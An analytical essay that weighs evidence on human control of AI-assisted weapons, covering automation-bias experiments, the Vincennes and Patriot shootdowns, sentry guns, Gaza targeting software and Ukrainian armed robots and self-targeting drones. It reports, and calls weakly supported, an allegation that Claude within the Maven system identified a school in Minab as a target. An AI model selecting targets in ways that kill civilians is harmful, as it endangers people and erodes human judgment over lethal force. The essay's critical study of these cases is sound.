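A follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets an aggressive AI adviser in some blocks of the drone task, a cautious one in others, and none in the rest. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds, and with either adviser the cadets said they felt less responsible. But their sense of being in charge, measured indirectly, went up in the morally difficult rounds. So a cadet may say "the system advised it" while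 still sensing that the attack was his own act. What cadets say may matter more for human control, since an operator who feels less responsible has less reason to take a second look. Dobos and colleagues describe this worry as "moral buffering", the often unconscious use of the machine to avoid guilt.

*Split-Second Decisions* added time pressure. Hurrying people did not make them follow the AI's wrong suggestions more often. Participants felt less responsible with the AI, and this drop was larger when time was short, though they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI was wrong.

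This is mildly reassuring, and a little surprising because much of the case against human control rests on speed. However, coping well with pressure does not help an operator whose workload leaves no time to look at the target. Speed is also one of the real benefits of these aids. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which automated help let people reach a correct decision faster.

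### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to ask operators for their own judgment before they see the advice, but this looks weak by itself. Everyone in Holbrook's experiments committed to an answer first, and most people still reversed it when the robot gave a different one. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's answer straight away, so they can't show whether committing first helped at all. It could still be worth requiring on an armed robot, because investigators could use a log of the first answer to check whether the operator had identified a vehicle as a farm truck before the software labeled it an army truck.

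Some research outside the military supports forcing a delay. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others on cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept advice. The system might impose a pause before showing its recommendation, or show it only on request. These features reduced overtrust, but they were tested on people planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions. A pause would also be more practical against slow trucks than against incoming drones, which leave less time to respond.

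Explaining a system's advice to operators is less promising than prompting them to check it. Drawing on reviews of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues write that the best designs push people to check the advice independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a box reading "army truck: six wheels, canvas roof" gives the operator reasons to agree, whereas a prompt to count the wheels would make the operator look at the vehicle.

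Making the machine less human-like barely reduces how often people change their minds. Holbrook's online volunteers reversed 65.1 percent of their identifications when a plain camera unit gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent with an expressive humanoid. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the humanoid stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Wording may matter more. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working alongside software agents, people distrusted the agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and trusted it more when it reported that it had "marked" the target. The wording is only one possible explanation for the difference, but a designer could easily try "thinks" on a targeting screen.

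A stronger remedy is to withhold the recommendation. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Rovira and others, who found that highly reliable aids harmed people's decisions more when the aids recommended an action than when they only supplied information. This supports Sharkey's preference for the choice setting over the approval setting. Withholding the recommendation doesn't entirely remove the problem, since the software still selects what appears on the screen.

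*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping the design consistent when upgrading a system and telling existing users about any change. That seems sensible for a robot whose manufacturer may update the software every few months, but the advice comes from a case study, and nobody has shown by experiment how many errors it would prevent.

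### Vetoes and rare mistakes

The experiments by Holbrook, Kahn and Dobos did not test a veto, because nothing happened until the person made a choice. The closest evidence comes from older simulators. Cummings built a two-screen simulation of the job of controlling the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that people can redirect in flight. The controller watches the missiles and targets on a map and redirects missiles as the battle changes. An early test of a decision aid for this job showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not always improve the controller's performance.

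In a related simulation, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets in limited time. Software that acted unless the operator objected produced the best results on several measures, but operators who used it also showed signs of automation bias. An army would be tempted to use such software because it improves the average result, but the errors that get past the veto are the ones a busy supervisor is least likely to notice.

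The newer work also largely leaves out errors of omission, in which a person fails to react. When a robot will fire unless a person vetoes it, these are the errors that kill someone. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect them, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

The experiments probably also make operators look more watchful than they would be in the field, because the machines in them were wrong so often. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than a coin toss, and Kahn's adviser gave wrong advice about half the time. An army would not buy software that bad, and people are less watchful with better software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An experiment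 with ten or twelve decisions cannot reproduce what happens to an operator's attention after the software has been right 300 times in a row.

Other features of the laboratory could make operators look worse than they are. Participants usually had to choose between attacking and not attacking, whereas a real operator can often wait, move the camera or call someone. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, similarly criticizes earlier research for relying on short encounters and on dilemmas with no middle option. Real operators also know the area and have rules of engagement for cases of doubt. But the participants were not under fire, and Holbrook and colleagues expect that stress and mental load might make people trust a machine more.

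An army could settle much of this before it deployed a robot. Its own operators could work a whole night shift at the screen they would use in the field, watching recorded footage from real roads. The footage would include a few farm trucks that the software had labelled as army trucks. The share of those trucks that the operators refused to fire at would show what share of such errors they catch.

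## What happened when people supervised air defences, sentry guns and targeting software

Some real engagements are documented in almost as much detail as an experiment, because investigators could compare the machine's data with what the crew remembered. One of the fullest records concerns the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

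### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so identification was a human job. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic, while the Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the following sequence, in Greenwich time and nautical miles:

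| Time | Distance | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the airliner just after take-off |
| 06:49–06:50 | about 40 | Radio warnings begin, and nobody answers. Crew members hear a report of an F-14, an Iranian fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The captain tells the task force commander that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The commander agrees, but wants more warnings first |
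| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire. The aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 16 to 10 | A crew member reports that the aircraft is descending. The captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The ship's tapes show that Flight 655 climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. The crew labelled it an F-14 because one operator had picked up a military code once. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the airliner, so the code may have come from a fighter on the ground. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

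The report of a descent is harder to explain. The crew member who made it had a readout at his own station showing the altitude rising. A navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are already sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain's large screen could not show altitude in real time, and he was mostly using it to watch the speedboats.

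The captain of the Vincennes had known about the aircraft for about four minutes when he gave the order to fire, but he effectively had less than one minute to decide. Between the first report that the aircraft was descending and his decision, 20 to 30 seconds passed. The task force commander could have refused permission, but he was on another ship and relied on reports from the Vincennes, so his approval repeated the same mistake.

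The engagement met both conditions of ultimate human control, since a person decided to fire at this particular aircraft and could have chosen not to. It is poor evidence of automation bias, because the crew erred by going against what the machine showed.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored every warning. If Crowe was right, a better screen would not have saved the airliner, but he still recommended one that showed whether an aircraft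 was climbing or descending.

Although a person made the decision, no one was punished for it. Crist issued the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, no officer or sailor faced discipline. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

### Patriot in 2003: a wrong label, believed

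During the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, American crews operating Patriot, an army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, acted on false information on their screens.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot air-defence system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considers automatic mode necessary against ballistic missiles, which leave people too little time to respond, but too "brittle" for skies full of ordinary aircraft.

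Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) estimates that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training taught them to react fast and trust the system. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

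The battery's crew also had little other information. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its airmen knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release. This is fairly consistent with the British conclusion, since the British board counted the rules themselves among the causes.

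After this, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, whom CBS News named as Lieutenant Nathan White.

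So an officer gave the order that caused the shot without deciding to shoot. An army board wanted him reprimanded because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and failed to do so. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Under the army's safeguard, the meaning of "ready" depended on a switch somewhere else. A designer could easily repeat the mistake on the road robot with a button that prepares the gun in the approval setting but fires it in the overnight setting.

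### Why the crews believed it

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the 2003 war, and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this 18 percent rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, compared the war's nine ballistic missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000 of those flights.

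Both figures are correct, and the gap between them explains why trusting such a system is dangerous even when it is very accurate. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and 9 enemy missiles, it would raise 41 false alarms and 9 true ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would hit a friendly aircraft about four times out of five, although the software was right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights. An operator needs to know how often an alarm is true, which depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky.

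Hawley's 2007 account describes a culture among Patriot crews of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which the army drew from Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this warning. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

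The general in charge of army air defence afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert. The laboratory recommended better training and a redesign of the operator's role, so that soldiers, not software, would make the real decisions. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control.

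By 2017 Hawley was less hopeful. He reported that Patriot crews still rotated out of the job before they became good at it, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had judged the training inadequate for complex engagements in its report for 2013. Hawley had come to think it was in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. He also thought that without a properly trained crew, the weapon is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official classification.

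That is a serious judgment from someone who spent decades trying to make supervision work. It applies best to jobs like supervising Patriot, where operators sit through long, quiet watches and then have about a minute to act.

The American command restored human control after the second shootdown. The Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence, and the batteries launched nothing more in that campaign. Hawley notes that getting permission would often have taken longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, and that luckily no more missiles came.

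### Bode's study of air defence, and the engagements that nobody investigated

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode, who studies how weapons change international norms, sees such cases as part of a longer pattern. She and Tom Watts examined air defence systems, which at least 89 states operate. Since the 1960s, designers have automated more and more of the work because low-flying missiles left people too little time. The French Crotale system, for example, detects and tracks targets automatically, and its operator has limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

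Bode argues that this has reduced the operator's role to a minimum while making it harder. Operators have little to do until they must suddenly act, often within seconds. They may not understand how the system reached its conclusion, and after watching passively for a long time, they may not know what else is happening. She adds that by using these weapons routinely, states have quietly set a low standard for what counts as enough human control, while diplomats were still discussing the wording.

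The Patriot case supports most of this. The Vincennes case fits less well, because the ship's crew were active. They identified the aircraft, warned it and argued about it. They were under great pressure, but their system left the decision to them. "Minimal" describes a Patriot operator in automatic mode much better than it describes Captain Rogers of the Vincennes.

A bigger problem with the evidence is that Bode based the air-defence analysis on five failures: Flight 655, the two aircraft of 2003, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. These cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often, because navies and armies do not hold inquiries when an operator decides that an aircraft is harmless and does not fire.

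A few such moments are on record, mostly because they happened near a disaster. At least one other American ship had the same data on Flight 655 and read them correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weaker source, identifies the ship as the USS Sides, whose crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting speedboats at the time, which suggests that workload mattered more than the equipment.

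The captain of the Vincennes also held fire at first. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he had permission to shoot and an adviser was urging him to, but he waited about a minute and a half because it was not giving off the radar signals he expected from an attacker. This is how defenders of human judgment hope it will work. The day before, the USS Halsey had warned away a threatening-looking Iranian F-14 without firing.

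Holding fire can still be dangerous. In June 1988 the USS Halyburton almost continuously challenged an aircraft approaching Dubai. A British Airways flight obeyed the ship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

In another apparent success, Patriot units in 2003 left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The decision was sensible, but it is unclear whether crews or software made it.

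The amount of traffic suggests that failures were rare, but it is weak evidence of how well crews judged doubtful contacts. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week of July 1988, and American warships had been escorting tankers in the Gulf for about a year. Most of those airliners, however, were high up and easy to identify. A better measure would be the number of doubtful contacts that crews resolved correctly, but there is no public count.

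This objection weakens Bode's point about norms less than her point about operators, because the point about norms concerns what states are willing to deploy, not how often they get it wrong. But the record on norms is also mixed. The Air Force took firing authority away from the Patriot batteries, raising the standard of control after a lower one had failed, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

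### Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Air defences mostly shoot at machines, but South Korea and Israel have installed border guns that shoot at people. These are the existing weapons most like the road robot.

*Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report, describes sentry guns in South Korea and Israel. Samsung Techwin developed the South Korean gun, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It detects people by heat and movement and alerts soldiers in a command centre, who decide whether to fire. Israel's Sentry Tech is a line of remotely operated gun stations along the border with Gaza. When sensors detect someone approaching, an operator in a distant control room looks through the cameras and decides whether to fire.

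According to these descriptions, the software watches and a person decides whether to shoot. Sources disagree about what else the guns could do. Human Rights Watch reported that the Korean gun also has an automatic mode, but Samsung Techwin's spokesman said in 2010 that it could not fire by itself at what it detected. A few years earlier, an Israeli commander had said that the army would keep a person in the loop at least in the first phases of deployment.

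In these cases, the need for human approval may be a software setting, and an outsider cannot tell by looking at the gun whether it is on. Makers may also change how they describe their weapons. After a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack without human supervision, its maker, STM, replied that an operator fully controls its missions. Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Neither of STM's statements establishes what happened in Libya.

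Operators of border guns have much more time to decide than Patriot crews. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than five minutes to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for an operator to look properly, issue a warning through a loudspeaker and ask a superior.

### Targeting software in Gaza

Targeting support software proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, and the weapon used may be an ordinary bomb. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reviews the use of such software in Gaza. Israel's Habsora, or "Gospel", recommends places to bomb, and Lavender lists people as potential targets. According to the paper, officers have formal authority to approve or reject each proposal, but incentives, time pressure and automation bias make real control improbable.

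The figures behind this view come largely from anonymous officers. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew that about one in ten of the names was wrong. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey for a similar figure, that only about 90 percent of the identified targets were legitimate, but this probably comes from the same reporting.

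The Israeli military rejected this account, denying that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the software exists and that human approval is formally required, but they disagree about the role of the lists. The review times are an allegation from several insiders.

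If the officers described their work accurately, what they checked was a bigger problem than how long they spent checking. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but however long the officer looks, it cannot catch a male police officer or a fighter's male relative whom the software has mistaken for a fighter.

Küsters and Conradie also find no evidence that the software has reduced civilian deaths, and argue that the evidence suggests it has increased them. But the high death toll in Gaza is a weak test of the software, because it also reflects how many civilian deaths commanders were prepared to accept in each strike. They would have had to decide that even if people had compiled the target list.

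### The school in Minab

On the first day of open American hostilities against Iran in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. NDTV reported an estimated 120 children killed. According to Küsters and Conradie, Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

American forces used AI in this war. Küsters and Conradie describe the Maven Smart System, which helps operators identify and strike targets and sends proposals up the chain of command for approval. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. NDTV confirms that the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations.

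The claim that any of this software picked out the school is a weakly supported allegation. Küsters and Conradie write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target, and they cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article. The article's headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and refers to a more worrying truth, so it is an odd source for the claim that AI was to blame.

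The Pentagon's general statement that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously does not refute the claim, because the statement would still be true if software had proposed the building and a person had approved it. Küsters and Conradie blame the way people organised the review and do not claim that a machine acted alone.

A person working without AI could also have made this mistake, for example by treating a school beside a base as part of the base. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help, such as automatically checking each target against public sources like Google Maps. An alert from such a check would give the reviewer evidence from outside the target file, but someone would still need the time and authority to act on it.

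In 1988 investigators could tell from the navy's tapes which buttons the operators had pressed and what their consoles displayed. To settle what happened in Minab, investigators would need a similar record of who or what first listed the building, how old that information was, and what the approving officer saw and for how long. That record may not be made public. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out, according to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database. After a 2023 strike killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian whom American forces had mistaken for an al-Qaeda target, investigators for CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, interviewed more than forty witnesses. The command announced that the strike had complied with the law of war, but kept many of the facts secret.

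## Armed robots and drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers already use a robot much like the one on the village road. The Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun and three cameras. The public has no record of its engagements comparable to the navy's tapes from the Vincennes, so nearly everything known about it comes from the company and the units that use it.

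### A machine gun beside the road

On 10 December 2025, thick fog grounded most drones along part of the front. Ukraine's 5th Separate Assault Brigade expected the Russians to attack in the fog and sent an armed ground robot, the TW 12.7, to wait on a road. When an armoured carrier appeared on the monitor, an operator more than a kilometre away opened fire. The driver died, the carrier hit a tree, and aerial footage later showed six or seven bodies around it. NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026) bases this account on an interview with DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi.

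On most missions, the robot drives to a position and stays there for two or three days while its turret sweeps the area. The operator doesn't have to watch all the time, because the software sends an alert when it detects heat or movement. According to dev.ua's *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets*, one mode reports any change in the picture and another reports people. The thermal camera can detect a target at 600 to 700 metres, which gives the operator several minutes to look at anyone approaching on foot, as with the border guns.

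NV also describes a case from Ukraine's security service in which three Russian soldiers appeared while a robot was guarding a road. The operator identified them and fired, killing one. The gun pinned down another for half an hour, until an explosive drone killed him.

Of the road robot's four settings, this is closest to choice. The software signals that something is there, and a person works out what it is and decides whether to shoot. The alert still influences the operator, particularly one who looks up from another task to find that the software has already marked a blur as a person.

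LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that one TW 12.7 defended positions for 45 days, leaving every two days for maintenance and ammunition. Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of the company that ran it, said the Russians never hit the robot or worked out that it was there. Fakti.bg's *Robots don't bleed*, which relays a report in *The Telegraph*, says the robot can hold a position that usually needs three to six soldiers.

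Neither NV nor dev.ua explains what the gun does when it loses its link to the operator. The EurAsian Times reports that DevDroid's turret opens fire when the operator gives the command, so without a link it presumably does not fire, which leaves the decision with a person. NV says that small Starlink satellite terminals ended the communication problems of earlier robots. Yet Poritskyi expects future robots to need "semi-autonomous navigation in jammed environments". That would let a robot drive without its operator, but he does not say that it should also shoot without one.

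### How many there are

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions by ground robots in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. The figure comes from a system that gives units points for each successful mission they log. Units can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a good reason to log everything. The ministry also says it ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, and there is a push to build 50,000 by year's end, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026).

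These figures do not show how many robots carry guns, and Ukraine does not appear to publish that number. In January NV reported that only three companies were producing over 100 combat robots a month, but it is unclear whether that means 100 each or 100 between them. The army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, or almost 1,250 a month, so armed ones made up roughly a twelfth to a quarter of production at that time.

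Soldiers have also begun to attack with armed robots. In November 2026 Russian sources reported an assault by 28 armed Ukrainian robots near Lyman, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that no soldiers went with the robots and that Russian drones stopped the attack. When so many weapons move at once, human control depends on how many operators there are to control them. In June 2025 Ukraine sent roughly 100 small drones against Russian airbases, reportedly with one pilot for each drone, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026).

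### Marking a target and losing the link

Flying drones have a harder time with their links than a robot parked by a road. A pilot steers by live video, and the signal often fails close to the target, where the drone is flying low and the enemy has put its jammers. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine tests new kamikaze drones resistant to Russian jamming* calls electronic warfare one of Russia's key defences against drones. Some pilots use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. Terminal guidance is another answer, and it divides the work like this:

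1. The pilot flies towards the front, watches the video and finds a truck.
2. The pilot marks the truck on the screen.
3. Software keeps the truck in the centre of the picture and steers towards it.
4. Jamming may now cut the link.
5. The software completes the attack anyway.

A person has chosen this particular truck. If the design allows it, the pilot can still turn the drone away after marking the truck, but only while the link works. Suppose the pilot marks the truck from 1,000 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. It will hit in 40 seconds. If a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 500 metres from the truck, the pilot has had 20 seconds to change their mind, and no one can turn the drone away during the last 20.

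With many missiles, the power to cancel an attack ends earlier. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive, describes one kind to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches a missile, which later switches on its own seeker, finds the radar and destroys it. No one supervises the missile after launch, so no one can stop it if the radar turns out to be on top of a school. Operators have more control over some other missiles, such as the Patriot, which they can abort in flight.

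A drone pilot using terminal guidance usually decides later than a pilot who fires a missile at a radar, and has seen the target on video. But unlike the missile's pilot, the drone's pilot doesn't know exactly when control will end, because that depends on enemy jamming. A pilot who expects jamming should therefore treat marking a truck as the decision to fire. The software may also lose the truck behind some trees and pick up a different one on the other side, an error the pilot could correct if the link were still working.

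Terminal guidance therefore always meets one half of ultimate human control, but meets the other half only until the link fails. A designer could meet both by making the drone break off whenever it loses contact, but then jamming could stop the attack, which terminal guidance is meant to prevent. How much this matters depends on what can change in the remaining seconds. Little is likely to change around a tank in an open field, but on a village road, 20 seconds is long enough for a bus to pull up beside it.

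Ukraine uses a similar division of work against Russia's Shahed attack drones. The Odessa Journal reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said new interceptors automate up to 95 percent of an engagement. An operator still selects the Shahed and authorises the attack. Losing control for the last few seconds matters much less when nobody is aboard the target.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

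On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The story became widely known in August through Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station but had left its software to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

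Their evidence, as Kramer and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describe it, supports some parts of this account better than others:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and none in the group was sending radio signals | No pilot was steering by radio | A person could have fixed the exact target before launch |
| They carried cameras and stored pictures of the terrain | They found their way by landmarks | A drone flying to a fixed point could do the same |
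| They contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars | They had enough computing power to recognise objects | Other Russian weapons carry the same module |
| The module held code listing types of target | The software could pick out a propane tank by itself | Outsiders have only the Ukrainian description of the code |

The code is the most important evidence, because the other findings would also fit a drone that was just flying to a point on a map. The code has not been independently confirmed. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its product. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

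Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone seems rather weak proof. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes an analyst who describes the same module as a device for terminal guidance, which steers a drone at the end of its flight, and The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a cruise missile. The module and the missing antenna together are more convincing, because ordinary terminal guidance needs a link so that the pilot can mark the target, and these drones had no radio for this.

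If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon by both the ICRC's definition and the American one, and it worked much like the road robot on its overnight setting. People chose the place and the type of target, and software was to select the specific object. The drone was apparently heading for a tank and failed to get around a building, so the software did not select the three people who were killed. A drone without target recognition could have hit the same wall. But with no pilot steering, nobody had the chance to see the victims and turn the drone away.

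Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, since the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". But by Kramer's account, they had also selected a petrol station in a city. Anyone who did that could expect to kill civilians, with or without AI, so responsibility is not especially hard to trace here. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument works better for a drone that searches a wide area. Once the drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can count as control, and nobody may be able to find out afterwards what the drone had detected.

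Some experts defend such weapons by arguing that a drone with a camera can at least check what it is about to hit, while an ordinary shell cannot. This comparison is fair for an army that would otherwise use shells, but less fair for one that could use a drone with a pilot instead.

### Other claims that drones chose their targets

The best-known earlier claim is the UN panel's report about the Kargu-2 in Libya. The panel wrote that forces had programmed these drones to attack without a data connection to an operator. That describes how the drones were set up, but the panel did not trace any particular death to a choice made by software. Wreckage could not have shown whether an operator was in control, because the same drone can fly with or without one and would leave much the same remains. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas at least rule out a pilot using radio control.

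Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, he said. If true, this would be more serious than the petrol station case, because here the software would have been picking out people. But the claim seems to depend heavily on the word of a manufacturer, and manufacturers have an interest in claiming to be first.

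OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) says the V2U, a Russian drone, finds and attacks targets without a communication link and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. Software wrote that summary. Bondar called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians, so she evidently did not consider earlier reports sufficient documentation.

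After losing his post in the summer of 2026, Fedorov gave stronger evidence of what is being developed. He told an interviewer that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. According to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, the drone had flown in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. Meduza says that no one has reported deaths from these tests.

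These claims are easier to misread because Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". Fedorov announced an "autonomous" AI turret for shooting down drones, but razomua.media describes the turret as semi-autonomous.

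### Why Ukrainians keep a person in the decision

DevDroid's co-founder Oleg Prots says that making the company's turrets fully autonomous would pose no technical problem. He wants an operator to fire the final shot because of the "legal conflicts". He asks who would be responsible if the gun hit Ukrainian soldiers.

Bondar gives a similar reason in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She describes this as a matter of safety more than ethics.

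The risk that software will confuse the two armies is a good reason to keep a human operator, and soldiers who might be shot by their own robot will take it seriously. But if a later version made this mistake less often than tired operators do, the same reasoning would favour removing the operator. Judging the software by this mistake alone would also protect Ukrainian soldiers better than anyone else, because software could become very good at recognising Ukrainian uniforms and still be unable to tell that a Russian soldier is trying to surrender.

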